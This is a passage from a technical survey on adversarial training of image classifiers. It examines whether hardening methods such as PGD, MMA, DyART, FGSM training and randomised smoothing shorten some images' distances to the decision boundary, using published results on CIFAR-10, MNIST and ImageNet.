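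The lower bound still allows an image's distance to fall. If an image starts at a distance of 20 levels and the budget is 8, a successful step keeps the distance above 8. The distance could still fall from 20 to 9, which is a regression by this report's definition. Only a budget exactly equal to the distance rules out a fall, and the right budget changes with every image and every step.

When adversarial training starts from an ordinarily trained network, nearly every image is closer to the boundary than the budget, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the first network had no robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, so essentially all of its correctly classified images were that close. The second network classified 75% of images correctly but lost 33 percentage points under attack, so at least 44% of its correctly classified images were also closer to the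 boundary than the budget.

The theorem also assumes that the step lowers the worst loss for the image being considered, whereas a step on a whole batch only has to lower the average across the batch. According to *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025), a large budget can push altered images over the boundary. Training then bends the boundary to accommodate them, which can make the network worse at classifying images elsewhere.

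Ding and colleagues tested the prediction by following 500 random CIFAR-10 training images through adversarial training with an L2 budget of 2.5. After every epoch, they used a 1,000-step attack to estimate each image's distance to the decision boundary. Most distances started near zero. The average grew, and some distances rose above 2.5, but others stayed near zero throughout. At the end, 37.8% were still below 0.05.

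That fits the theorem well, but it is weaker evidence of regressions, because these images mostly stayed near the boundary and the experiment doesn't compare their final distances with those on a fully trained undefended network. The 37.8% may also include many images that the network misclassified.

Very large budgets provide another test. A network trained with an L∞ budget of 24/255 from the start was about 10% accurate at every budget, no better than guessing among ten classes. When Ding and colleagues raised the budget gradually from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs, the network reached 58.4% on unaltered images and 41.1% at 8/255. Starting small keeps the budget below more images' distances to the decision boundary in the early epochs, in line with the theorem. The gradual start made almost no difference when the final budget was 8/255.

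### MMA: a separate budget for each image

The obvious remedy is to set each image's budget to its current distance. Ding and colleagues call this Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training. A step goes as follows:

1. Separate the batch into images that the network currently gets right and images that it gets wrong.
2. For each image it gets right, run PGD with the distance found in the previous epoch as the budget.
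3. Keep the direction of the resulting change and adjust its length by repeated halving until the altered image lies on the boundary. Store that length for the next epoch.
4. Leave out altered images whose length exceeds a limit d_max.
5. Update the weights, using the misclassified images unaltered and the correctly classified ones both unaltered (with weight 1/3) and altered (with weight 2/3).

If the stored distance is 5 grey levels and PGD fools the network at 5, the search in step 3 runs between 0 and 5. It might stop at 3.2, which then becomes the budget. If PGD fails at 5, the search moves further out along the same direction.

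For one image, a small enough step of this kind increases the distance. For a batch, MMA is designed to raise the *sum* of the distances, counting each one only up to d_max, so one image's distance can still shrink while another's grows. In the threshold example with d_max = 1, the two distances always add up to 1, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 score equally. With d_max = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the A's are 0.2 short of the cap and the B's are above it, so moving the threshold to 0.5 raises the sum even though it brings the boundary closer to the B's. Ding and colleagues contrast this with the classical support vector machine, which maximises the smallest distance, and leave that goal to later work.

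In the experiment with 500 training images, MMA left 20.4% of them within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 37.8% for training with the fixed budget. Ding and colleagues write that MMA increases every image's distance from the boundary, but the histograms they published for the two networks can't show whether each distance grew. They had each image's distance at every epoch, so they could have counted the images whose distance shrank.

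MMA-trained networks had robust accuracies close to those of ordinary adversarial training at the usual budget and better at large ones. With d_max = 32/255, MMA scored 84.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 47.2% at 8/255 and 18.9% at 16/255. Adversarial training with a fixed budget of 8/255 scored 85.1%, 46.5% and 12.3%. The robust accuracies were measured with PGD attacks on each network and attacks made for other networks.

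### DyART: more weight on the smallest distances

Xu and colleagues designed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) to reduce the negative speeds that they had found. Instead of lowering the loss at an altered image, it puts a cost directly on the distance R:

h(R) = e^(−αR)/α if R is below a cut-off r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty falls as R grows, most steeply at small R, so an extra grey level of distance reduces it more for an image close to the boundary. The method must start with correctly classified images, so the first ten epochs are ordinary training. After that, each step finds the nearest boundary point for every correctly classified image, discards those that fail a check, and computes the gradient of h with the speed formula. It then updates the weights using this penalty plus the usual loss on unaltered images.

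Finding the nearest boundary point exactly would require a separate calculation for each wrong label. To avoid this, DyART replaces the highest wrong score with a smooth combination of all the wrong scores, which gives a "soft" boundary slightly closer to the image than the real one. Even so, a training step with 20 search iterations, the number used in the main experiments, took 1,171 milliseconds, compared with 531 for adversarial training with ten PGD steps.

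On the ordinarily trained network from the one-step experiment, DyART reduced the share of negative speeds among images within 4/255 of the boundary from 29.2% to 15.3%. Over a whole training run, the share stayed lower with DyART than with adversarial training, but it never reached zero.

Some of the remaining movement towards inputs follows from DyART's design. In the threshold example, with α = 3 and the cut-off at 1, the total penalty is 0.176 at c = 0.3 and 0.149 at c = 0.5, so DyART would move the boundary 0.2 closer to the B, as adversarial training does. DyART also doesn't penalise images beyond r₀, so an image's distance can fall from any larger value to r₀ without penalty. Neither DyART nor MMA compares an image's distance with its distance on an earlier network, unlike later training methods that penalise losses between two models.

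Xu and colleagues compared DyART with earlier methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Their comparison included TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack, and GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images that PGD can fool in fewer steps. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly:

| Training method | Unaltered | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
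| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 79.08 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 76.72 | 38.16 | 7.55 |
| DyART, α = 3 | 85.55 | 79.21 | 54.69 | 20.79 |
| DyART, α = 0 | 85.10 | 78.68 | 54.78 | 21.55 |

MMA has a small advantage at 8/255 in its own paper but is nine points behind here. The two papers use different networks, training schedules and attacks, so the stronger attack may be only part of the reason.

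The two DyART rows are more informative about the mechanism. With α = 0, every image below the cut-off has the same weight, so the method gives no priority to small distances, yet it still matches the main version at 8/255. The main version gives them hardly any priority either. Its weights are e^(−αR), and with α = 3 and a cut-off of 16/255, they fall only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the cut-off. DyART's gain over adversarial training therefore probably comes more from working on the distance itself, and from ignoring images that are already far enough away, than from favouring the most vulnerable ones.

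Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, try to separate such contributions. They start from an older, simpler method that estimates the distance by dividing the difference between two scores by its steepness at the image. They then add DyART's components one at a time, including the ordinary training at the start and the exponential cost. They judge each version by its robust accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack, not by losses on individual images.

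DyART roughly halved the share of vulnerable images whose distance to the boundary shrank in one measured step, and MMA left fewer images close to the boundary. But neither paper shows that its method removes regressions, because neither compares each image's distance on the finished network with its distance on an undefended one.

### Which images should get more weight?

Methods from 2026 also vary the strength of training, but they often set it using a quantity that is easier to compute than the distance to the boundary. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the fixed 8/255 with a budget for each image that depends on how confident the network is about that image compared with other images. Confidence is a poor guide to distance. An image whose φ is 10 and falls by 5 per grey level is about 2 levels from the boundary, while one whose φ is 4 and falls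 by 0.5 per level is about 8 levels away, even though the network is less confident about it. Xu and colleagues make the same objection to earlier methods that weighted images by φ.

*Taming the Long Tail* (2026) sets the budget by class and raises it gradually early in training. The gradual start resembles the schedule that allowed training to succeed at 24/255. But all cat images, for example, still share one budget, so it will be larger than some images' distance to the decision boundary and smaller than others'.

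Weighting can also go wrong in the opposite direction. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) derives a weight for each altered image that must include a correction for the image's vulnerability. The correction requires too much computation, and omitting it drives the weights of hard images almost to zero, so training concentrates on the easiest ones. The practical version avoids this with a weight of e^(−0.001f), where f is the quantity the attack increases. Two images whose values of f differ by 5 then have weights within half a per cent of each other, which is very close to no weighting.

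Researchers also disagree about whether hard images should get more weight. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that these images should get less. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network got them wrong during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised robust accuracy on the test images from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%.

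Their explanation is that adversarial training memorises hard images without learning anything from them that carries over to others. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images was as high as 100% when they were in the training set, but 0% when they were left out. Leaving out easy images caused no such collapse. Adversarial training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, which is worse than guessing, although ordinary training on the same images gave 77.60% accuracy on unaltered test images.

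In a simplified model, memorising some images can reduce accuracy on others. Each normal input has one strong feature, x₀, that the attacker can't cancel within the budget. Hard inputs lack x₀ but have a memorised feature that is zero on normal inputs. After adversarial training on m normal and n hard inputs, the classifier's weights on x₀ and the memorised feature are in the ratio m to n. Lee and colleagues prove that both ordinary and robust accuracy on normal inputs fall as n grows. In their formula, n has this effect only if the classifier's constant offset is nonzero.

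With no offset and an attacker who can change both features, the L∞ distance from a correctly classified normal input to the boundary is |x₀ · m/(m + n)|. With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard inputs, every such distance is 20% shorter than it would be after training on the normal inputs alone. Lee and colleagues' accuracy formula assumes the attacker can change only x₀ on normal inputs, so it leaves out this effect. Because this compares two hardened classifiers, it shows that hard inputs can reduce how much other inputs gain from hardening, but not that those other inputs end up closer to the boundary than they were in the undefended classifier.

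Removing the hard images improved the robust score but lowered accuracy on unaltered test images from 87.19% to 84.70%, so at least 2.49% of the test images went from a positive distance to zero. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the hard images but train the network to be less certain about their labels, with less certainty for harder images. They report that this improves robustness.

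## Inputs the hardened network misclassifies without any attack

If the undefended network classifies an image correctly and the hardened network does not, the image's minimal adversarial distance has fallen from a positive value to zero. This is the most complete regression possible, because the hardened network fails on the image without any attack. Running each network once on the unaltered image is enough to prove the regression, with no need for an attack or verifier.

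### A lower bound from two accuracies

Even without results for single images, the two networks' ordinary accuracies can show that some images fell to zero. Write A for the undefended network's accuracy and A′ for the hardened network's. Let L be the share of images lost (right before hardening, wrong after) and G the share gained (wrong before, right after). Images that both networks get right count equally towards A and A′, so they cancel:

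A − A′ = L − G, and therefore L = (A − A′) + G.

Since G can't be negative, L is at least the drop in accuracy, and it is larger whenever hardening corrects any image. L can't exceed 1 − A′, the hardened network's error rate. If accuracy falls from 90 to 85 images out of 100, at least 5 images fell to zero. If hardening also corrected 4 other images, 9 fell to zero. At most 15 could have, because the hardened network misclassifies only 15.

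Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, give test accuracies for networks with and without hardening. They used PGD training and training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which replaces the PGD search with a single step. The last two columns follow from the accuracies:

| Network and hardening | Undefended | Hardened | Fell to zero, at least | Fell to zero, at most |
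|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four layers, PGD | 94.1% | 78.2% | 15.9% | 21.8% |
| MNIST, four layers, FGSM | 94.1% | 97.8% | 0% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, three layers, PGD | 75.7% | 80.2% | 0% | 19.8% |
| MNIST, three layers, FGSM | 75.7% | 91.0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Traffic signs, six layers, PGD | 80.0% | 61.3% | 18.7% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, PGD | 65.0% | 59.3% | 5.7% | 40.7% |

In the first row, between 1,590 and 2,180 of the 10,000 MNIST test images were classified correctly before hardening but misclassified after it, even without an attack. The minimum drops to 1,560 if the undefended accuracy is 93.8%, as the paper reports elsewhere. The same hardening raised robust accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3 from 0.0% to 63.2%, so many more images became robust to that attack than became misclassified without one.

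FGSM training instead raised the three-layer network's accuracy from 75.7% to 91.0%, so the network correctly classified at least 1,530 images that it had misclassified before. It could also have started misclassifying up to 900 images that it had classified correctly, but the exact number, which may be zero, can't be determined from the accuracies.

Hardening may not have caused that rise. Bosman and colleagues took the undefended networks from earlier research but trained the hardened versions themselves and tuned the training settings. The undefended network's accuracy of 75.7% is very low for MNIST, and the other eleven undefended networks all reached at least 94.1%. Better settings could explain much of the improvement. For the same reason, the 15.9-point drop comes from comparing two training recipes that differ in more than their use of adversarial examples.

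As with the seven regressions of 2017, retraining alone may account for some of the lost images. On average, retraining adds as much to G as to L, so it cancels out of the accuracy drop. The drop therefore reflects the effect of hardening better than L does, but L is what matters to someone replacing one network with the other.

### Leaving out misclassified inputs

Many analyses can't show these regressions because they cover only correctly classified images. The robustness distributions of Bosman and colleagues are an example. This is a reasonable way to describe one network, since a misclassified image has no safe distance to measure. In a comparison, however, it removes exactly the images that lost their whole distance. Four invented images show the effect:

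| Image | d(x), undefended | d(x), hardened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 |
| B | 0.04 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Mean over all four | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mean over correctly classified | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Every image has become easier to attack, yet the mean distance over correctly classified images has risen from 0.07 to 0.10. This is because A and B, which had the shortest distances, are now misclassified and excluded from the mean.

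The four-layer MNIST network is a real but milder case. Bosman and colleagues examined the first 100 test images and report a mean distance of 0.073 over the 93 that the undefended network classified correctly. For the PGD-trained network, the mean was 0.290 over 77 images. The PGD-trained network therefore misclassified at least 16 images that the undefended network got right. Their distances fell to zero, but the second mean excludes them. If every misclassified image is counted as zero, the means are 0.068 and 0.223, so hardening still increased the average distance, but by a factor of 3.3 rather than the 4.0 implied by the reported means.

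Bosman and colleagues also report an increase in robustness "for the entire set of verified inputs", but that set excludes the images whose robustness fell to zero.

Robust accuracy changes in the same way if the denominator includes only correctly classified images, as it does in some papers. The PGD-trained network's 63.2% at a budget of 0.3 becomes 80.8%, because it classified only 78.2% of the unaltered images correctly. Including only images that *both* networks classify correctly at least tests them on the same images, but it still excludes every image that only the hardened network misclassifies without an attack.

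### The accuracy cost for the strongest classifiers

*VanillaBench* compares the 186 hardened models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. The gaps below are averages over the models that could be matched to a published accuracy for the same architecture. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

| Dataset and budget | Average accuracy gap | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, AutoAttack |
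|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On ImageNet, an average of at least 8.5% of images went from correctly classified to misclassified after hardening, without any attack. This figure is approximate because the bound requires both accuracies to come from the same images, and *VanillaBench* takes the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections. Its headline averages also include substitute accuracies for architectures with no published result. For CIFAR-100, the average drop in accuracy is 17.5 points, but the substitute accuracy for the most robust model, 95.34%, appears to be a CIFAR-10 result.

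Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four leading hardened ImageNet classifiers. The latest dates from 2024, but researchers still treat all four as the state of the art. The best, a Swin-L, classified 79.7% of 1,000 unaltered images correctly and 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. It therefore misclassified about a fifth of the images without any attack, so their distance to an error was zero, though an undefended network would get some of those wrong too.

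Certified training, which hardens a network so that a verifier can prove its robustness, can lower accuracy on unaltered images much more than adversarial training does. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 to imitate an adversarially trained one while keeping its own robustness provable. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images was 73.6% for the adversarially trained network and 53.7% for the certified one, so at least 19.9% of the images were classified correctly by the first hardened network and misclassified by the second without any attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack also fell, from 42.0% to 36.7%. However, the verifier could prove the certified network's robustness for 35.8% of the images, whereas for the adversarially trained network it failed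 on all of the first ten it tried. The drop in accuracy on unaltered images was 9.5 points at 2/255 and less than one point on MNIST.

### An inherent trade-off, or too little data and capacity?

One explanation is that robustness and accuracy sometimes require different classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an informal theorem that, for some kinds of data, a classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak clues, but every robust classifier has to ignore them.

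Suppose the label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong number, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and 100 weak numbers, each equal to 0.3 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak numbers averages 30 or −30, with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can move every number by 0.6 can change the 0.3 to −0.3, and the sum then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong number keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attacker. No classifier can do better under attack, because moving each weak number by 0.3 removes all the information in it. Switching to the robust classifier therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by 4.9 points, regardless of data or capacity.

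*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer and data in bell-shaped clusters. Except in a special case, adversarial training in this setting lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

The competing view is that the classifiers are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that in two-class problems where the boundary can take any shape, the most robust boundary stays close to the most accurate one. The gap is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. Only inputs within that gap can be classified correctly by the most accurate classifier but misclassified by the most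 robust one without any attack.

The theorem limits how far the boundary moves, but the loss in accuracy depends on how many inputs the boundary moves past. It is therefore consistent with the example with the weak numbers, where nearly every input lies within 0.6 of the more accurate boundary. The limit is also loose for images, since the constant typically grows with the number of pixel values. With a finite training set, the proof requires more than ε^(−1.5d) examples, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 images. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

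Experiments suggest that older networks could have avoided much of the accuracy they lost to hardening. According to *VanillaBench*, the average accuracy of hardened ImageNet models on unaltered images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Architectures and training methods changed together over those years, so the rise doesn't show the effect of capacity alone. The number of parameters doesn't fully explain the loss either. Bosman and colleagues also report on a convolutional MNIST network with 1.6 million parameters, which scored 98.6% undefended and 98.8% after PGD training with a budget of 0.3. The four-layer network that fell to 78.2% at the same budget has 2.9 million parameters.

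The training method may itself cause some of these errors. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 training images that an attack could cause to be misclassified with a change of only 0.8/255. Reducing the training perturbation on those images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 improved accuracy on unmodified images and left robustness almost unchanged. Reducing it on the other images made the network much less robust. This suggests that the network misclassifies some unmodified images because of training perturbations that do almost nothing for robustness.

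The strongest case for more data comes from *Double Visual Defense* (2025), which applied adversarial training to CLIP, a type of network that learns to match images with text. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, was trained from the start on about a billion images from the web. It correctly classified 74.8% of unaltered ImageNet images, and 60.0% of a sample of 1,000 under attack at 4/255. Two of OpenAI's undefended CLIP models scored 75.5% and 76.6% on unaltered images. But ΔCLIP is a larger network trained on different data, and an undefended network of the same size trained on the same data might have scored higher. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ΔCLIP scored 37.8%, compared with 62.6% for one of the OpenAI models.

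The same paper includes networks that started as OpenAI's CLIP and then had a short period of adversarial training on ImageNet alone, so they can be compared directly with the original CLIP. The accuracy of one of them, TeCoA⁴, fell only from 75.5% to 74.9% on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they are hard for ordinary classifiers, it fell from 70.8% to 19.8%, so at least 51% of those images went from being classified correctly to being misclassified without any attack. TeCoA², hardened with a smaller perturbation budget, gained 4.6 points on ImageNet but lost 38.3 on ImageNet-A. The paper suggests that the networks overfitted to ImageNet because the hardening data were too narrow.

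## Regressions under other kinds of perturbation

A network hardened against one kind of change can become easier to fool with another. Most adversarial training limits the L∞ size of the change, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but only slightly. An attacker who changes a few pixels by a large amount exceeds that limit, and the training does nothing to keep the decision boundary away from the resulting images.

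### Three distance measures on MNIST

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested Mądry and colleagues' hardened MNIST network, which was trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3. They ran many attacks on it and on an undefended network, and recorded the smallest change that any attack found for each image, counting images the network already got wrong as zero. They also tested a network without adversarial training that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. The table gives the median distances.

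| Measure | Undefended | L∞-hardened | Rounded pixels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| L2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| L0 (pixels changed) | 9 | 4 | 11 |

Only the median L0 perturbation fell, from 9 pixels for the undefended network to 4 for the hardened one. Schott and colleagues write in their introduction that L2 perturbations are also as small for the hardened network as for undefended ones, but the hardened network's median L2 perturbation was about a quarter larger.

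A drop in the median distance means that at least one image's distance fell, and robust accuracy gives a minimum for how many did. With up to 12 changed pixels, the attacks fooled the hardened network on every image but failed to fool the undefended network on 19% of them. For at least those 19%, the smallest change found was smaller for the hardened network.

These falls aren't proven regressions, because all the distances come from attacks, which can miss smaller perturbations. Schott and colleagues used only two L0 attacks. One adds salt-and-pepper noise until the label changes. The other starts from such noise and restores pixels one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong. The hardened network was easier to fool with both attacks, and the median distance with noise alone fell from 44 pixels to 13.5. The two networks may also differ in ways other than hardening, since they downloaded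 one and built the other themselves.

### How a threshold stops small changes but not large ones

MNIST images are nearly black and white. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, report that over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes nearly all of an attacker's changes if they are limited to 0.3 per pixel. When they rounded the inputs of an ordinary network, the error rate under a multi-step attack with that limit was at most 11.4%.

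Adversarial training found much the same trick by itself. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined the first layer of the network by Mądry and colleagues. Almost all its filters had very small weights. The three exceptions each responded to a single pixel, and only once it passed a threshold:

0.6 · max(0, x − 0.3), 1.34 · max(0, x − 0.3) and 0.86 · max(0, x − 0.7).

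All three stay at zero no matter how many background pixels the attacker raises from 0 to 0.3, but raising a pixel to 1 activates all of them.

An invented example shows how this can shorten some distances while lengthening others. An image has 100 black background pixels, and a classifier is right as long as their values sum to less than 5. Hardening replaces each pixel value x in the sum with 2.5 · max(0, x − 0.3).

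| Measure | Before | After | How to reach the boundary after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.05 | 0.32 | all 100 pixels to 0.32 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 1.55 | seven pixels to 0.586 |
| L1 | 5 | 2.9 | two pixels to 1, one to 0.9 |
| L0 | 5 | 3 | the same three pixels |

The threshold blocks small changes, but the factor of 2.5 shortens the L0 and L1 distances, because each fully changed pixel now lowers the score by 1.75 instead of 1. With a factor of 1.43, a white pixel would count as much as before and the L0 distance would stay at 5. The network that only rounds its pixels supports this distinction, since it matched the hardened network's L∞ median of 0.34 but had a higher L0 median than the undefended network. Thresholding therefore explains why a few large changes still work, but not why fewer of them are enough on the hardened network.

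### L1 distances: little change on average

Like L0, L1 allows an attacker to concentrate on a few pixels. Besides the L∞ searches described earlier, Carlini and colleagues ran L1 searches for the same 90 pairs of an image and a target label:

| | Undefended | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Searches finished | 6 of 90 | 64 of 90 |
| Mean distance, finished searches | 1.731 | 6.36 |
| Mean of the smallest distance found, all 90 | 7.492 | 8.128 |

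Over all 90 pairs, the mean distance was 8% higher on the hardened network, whereas the corresponding L∞ mean more than tripled. But 84 of the undefended distances and 26 of the hardened ones are only upper bounds, so the true average may not have risen. The 64 finished searches on the hardened network guarantee a mean of at least 4.5, which is below the undefended upper bound of 7.492.

The true average probably did rise. On the six undefended pairs where the verifier finished, it shortened the attack's distances by an average of 35%, compared with 6% on the 64 hardened pairs. If the attack overestimated the distances by as much on the unfinished undefended pairs, their true distances are well below the ones it found. Six pairs are too few to rely on, and Carlini and colleagues set the L1 comparison aside for that reason. They don't report how many pairs' L1 distances fell.

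L1 distance is harder for the verifier because Reluplex handles sums and ReLU units but not absolute values. Carlini and colleagues wrote |x| as max(0, 2x) − x, which adds 784 ReLU units, one per pixel, to a network that had fewer than 100.

Tramèr and Boneh compared the robust accuracy of an undefended network and an L∞-hardened one on 1,000 MNIST images. With an L1 budget of 10, accuracy was 12.4% for the undefended network and 12.1% for the hardened one. With an L2 budget of 2, hardening raised it from 8.5% to 11.3%. These totals depend on running every attack in the set. Under one L1 attack alone, the hardened network looked 54 points better than the undefended one, and under another it looked 57 points worse. Totals can also be nearly equal when many images regressed, if about as many improved.

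### A proved trade-off between L∞ and L1

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data, no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 changes. Their inputs follow the same pattern as the example with weak numbers in the last section. Each input has one of two equally likely labels, one strong number, and d weak numbers that average η times the label. The attacker has either an L∞ budget of 2η or an L1 budget of 2. Any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

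The proof needs only one attack of each kind. Take η = 0.3:

1. The L∞ attacker starts with an input labelled +1 and lowers every weak number by 0.6. The strong number is still usually +1, but the weak numbers now average −0.3.
2. The L1 attacker starts with an input labelled −1 and reverses its strong number, which costs 2. The strong number is now usually +1, and the weak numbers still average −0.3.
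3. The two altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution but have opposite labels. If a classifier answers +1 on 70% of such inputs, it is right 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second.

The same holds with the labels swapped, so the accuracies under these two attacks always add up to 100%. An attacker who chooses the worst change for each input can only lower these accuracies.

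Hardening can cause L1 regressions on nearly every input. With 100 weak numbers, an undefended classifier that uses their sum has a typical L∞ distance of 0.3 and a typical L1 distance of 30. A hardened classifier that uses only the strong number has an L∞ and L1 distance of 1 when it is right. Hardening therefore more than triples the typical L∞ distance but reduces the L1 distance on about 99.8% of inputs.

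The theorem requires budgets large enough to reverse the strong number or the average of the weak ones, and no feature that survives both attacks. Photographs may well have features that survive both. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results were far from the worst case. Hardening against L∞ changes of 4/255 raised robust accuracy against L1 changes of 2000/255 from 0% to 16.4%, and hardening against L1 raised robust accuracy against L∞ from 0% to 53.4%.

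They prove a similar result for L∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts, where the average error approaches 50% as the attacker gains more positions to move the strong number to. On CIFAR-10, L∞ hardening didn't reduce average robustness to rotations and shifts either.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Models can also lose robustness to the kind of perturbation they were trained to resist. FGSM training uses a single-step attack, so it takes much less compute than PGD training, but it can fail suddenly. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Around epoch 13, accuracy under the one-step attack jumped while accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack collapsed. According to *SORA* (2026), when this happens, accuracy under multi-step attacks usually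 drops to 0% within a few epochs.

This happens because FGSM training uses only one altered image, at the edge of the budget, and not any of the images between it and the original. Suppose the network misclassifies an image once it has moved 6 or more grey levels in the attack direction. Training on the image at 8 levels can produce a network that is right up to 2 levels, wrong from 3 to 6, and right again at 7 and 8. The one-step attack now fails, but the smallest change in that direction that causes an error has fallen from 6 levels to 3.

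Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli observed this pattern in cross-sections of the decision boundary. After the collapse, a new piece of boundary appeared along the attack direction, and small FGSM steps fooled the network more effectively than large ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also includes a plot of a collapsed network that appears robust at the full perturbation budget but fails at smaller perturbations.

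These are regressions compared with the same network a few epochs earlier. If an image resisted every change of up to 8/255 before the collapse but fails within 8/255 afterward, its distance has shrunk. It is much less clear that distances fall below those of an undefended network. In the example above, the final distance of 3 levels is a regression if the undefended distance was 4, but an improvement if it was 1. Robust accuracy at 8/255 can't distinguish these cases, because it is about 0% for both the collapsed and the undefended network. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network that Xu and colleagues measured, most distances were already below 4/255.

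Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, come closer to a comparison. They use an L∞ attack called Frank-Wolfe and measure its distortion, which they define as the L2 length of the perturbation divided by the greatest length the budget allows. Distortion is near its maximum on networks trained with PGD, drops sharply during the collapse, and is also low on undefended networks. Low distortion means that the gradient's signs kept changing along the attack's path. It doesn't measure the minimal adversarial distance, so a collapsed network and an undefended one can have similar distortion but quite different distances.

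On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues found that a network with this kind of failure was still harder to fool than its undefended counterpart. Both were Inception v3 networks, and the table shows the percentage of 10,000 images that each misclassified with a budget of 16/256:

| Attack | Undefended | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
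| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |

The one-step result greatly exaggerates the benefit. On the hardened network, a random first step worked better than a gradient step, because the network's gradients near the image pointed in directions that didn't help the attack. Still, the hardened network made fewer errors under all three attacks. Longer attacks might have closed the gap, and individual images may have regressed either way.

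The failure still occurs in recent work, though there are several ways to avoid it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), training with a modified single step reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, while the same recipe with an ordinary FGSM step collapsed on one of three random starts. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that, on a dataset of photographs in 256 categories, FGSM training from scratch produced almost no robustness at a perturbation budget of 8. Adapting a pretrained network by changing only its bias terms was stable at budgets below 24. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular answer. It finds that the network's predictions on altered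 images of the same class are much more similar after FGSM training than after PGD training.

### How randomised smoothing shrinks a class region

Randomised smoothing hardens a classifier without changing its weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If the top label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, no change with an L2 size below

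r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, r is 0.64. More noise allows a larger guarantee, but it also mixes in labels from farther away.

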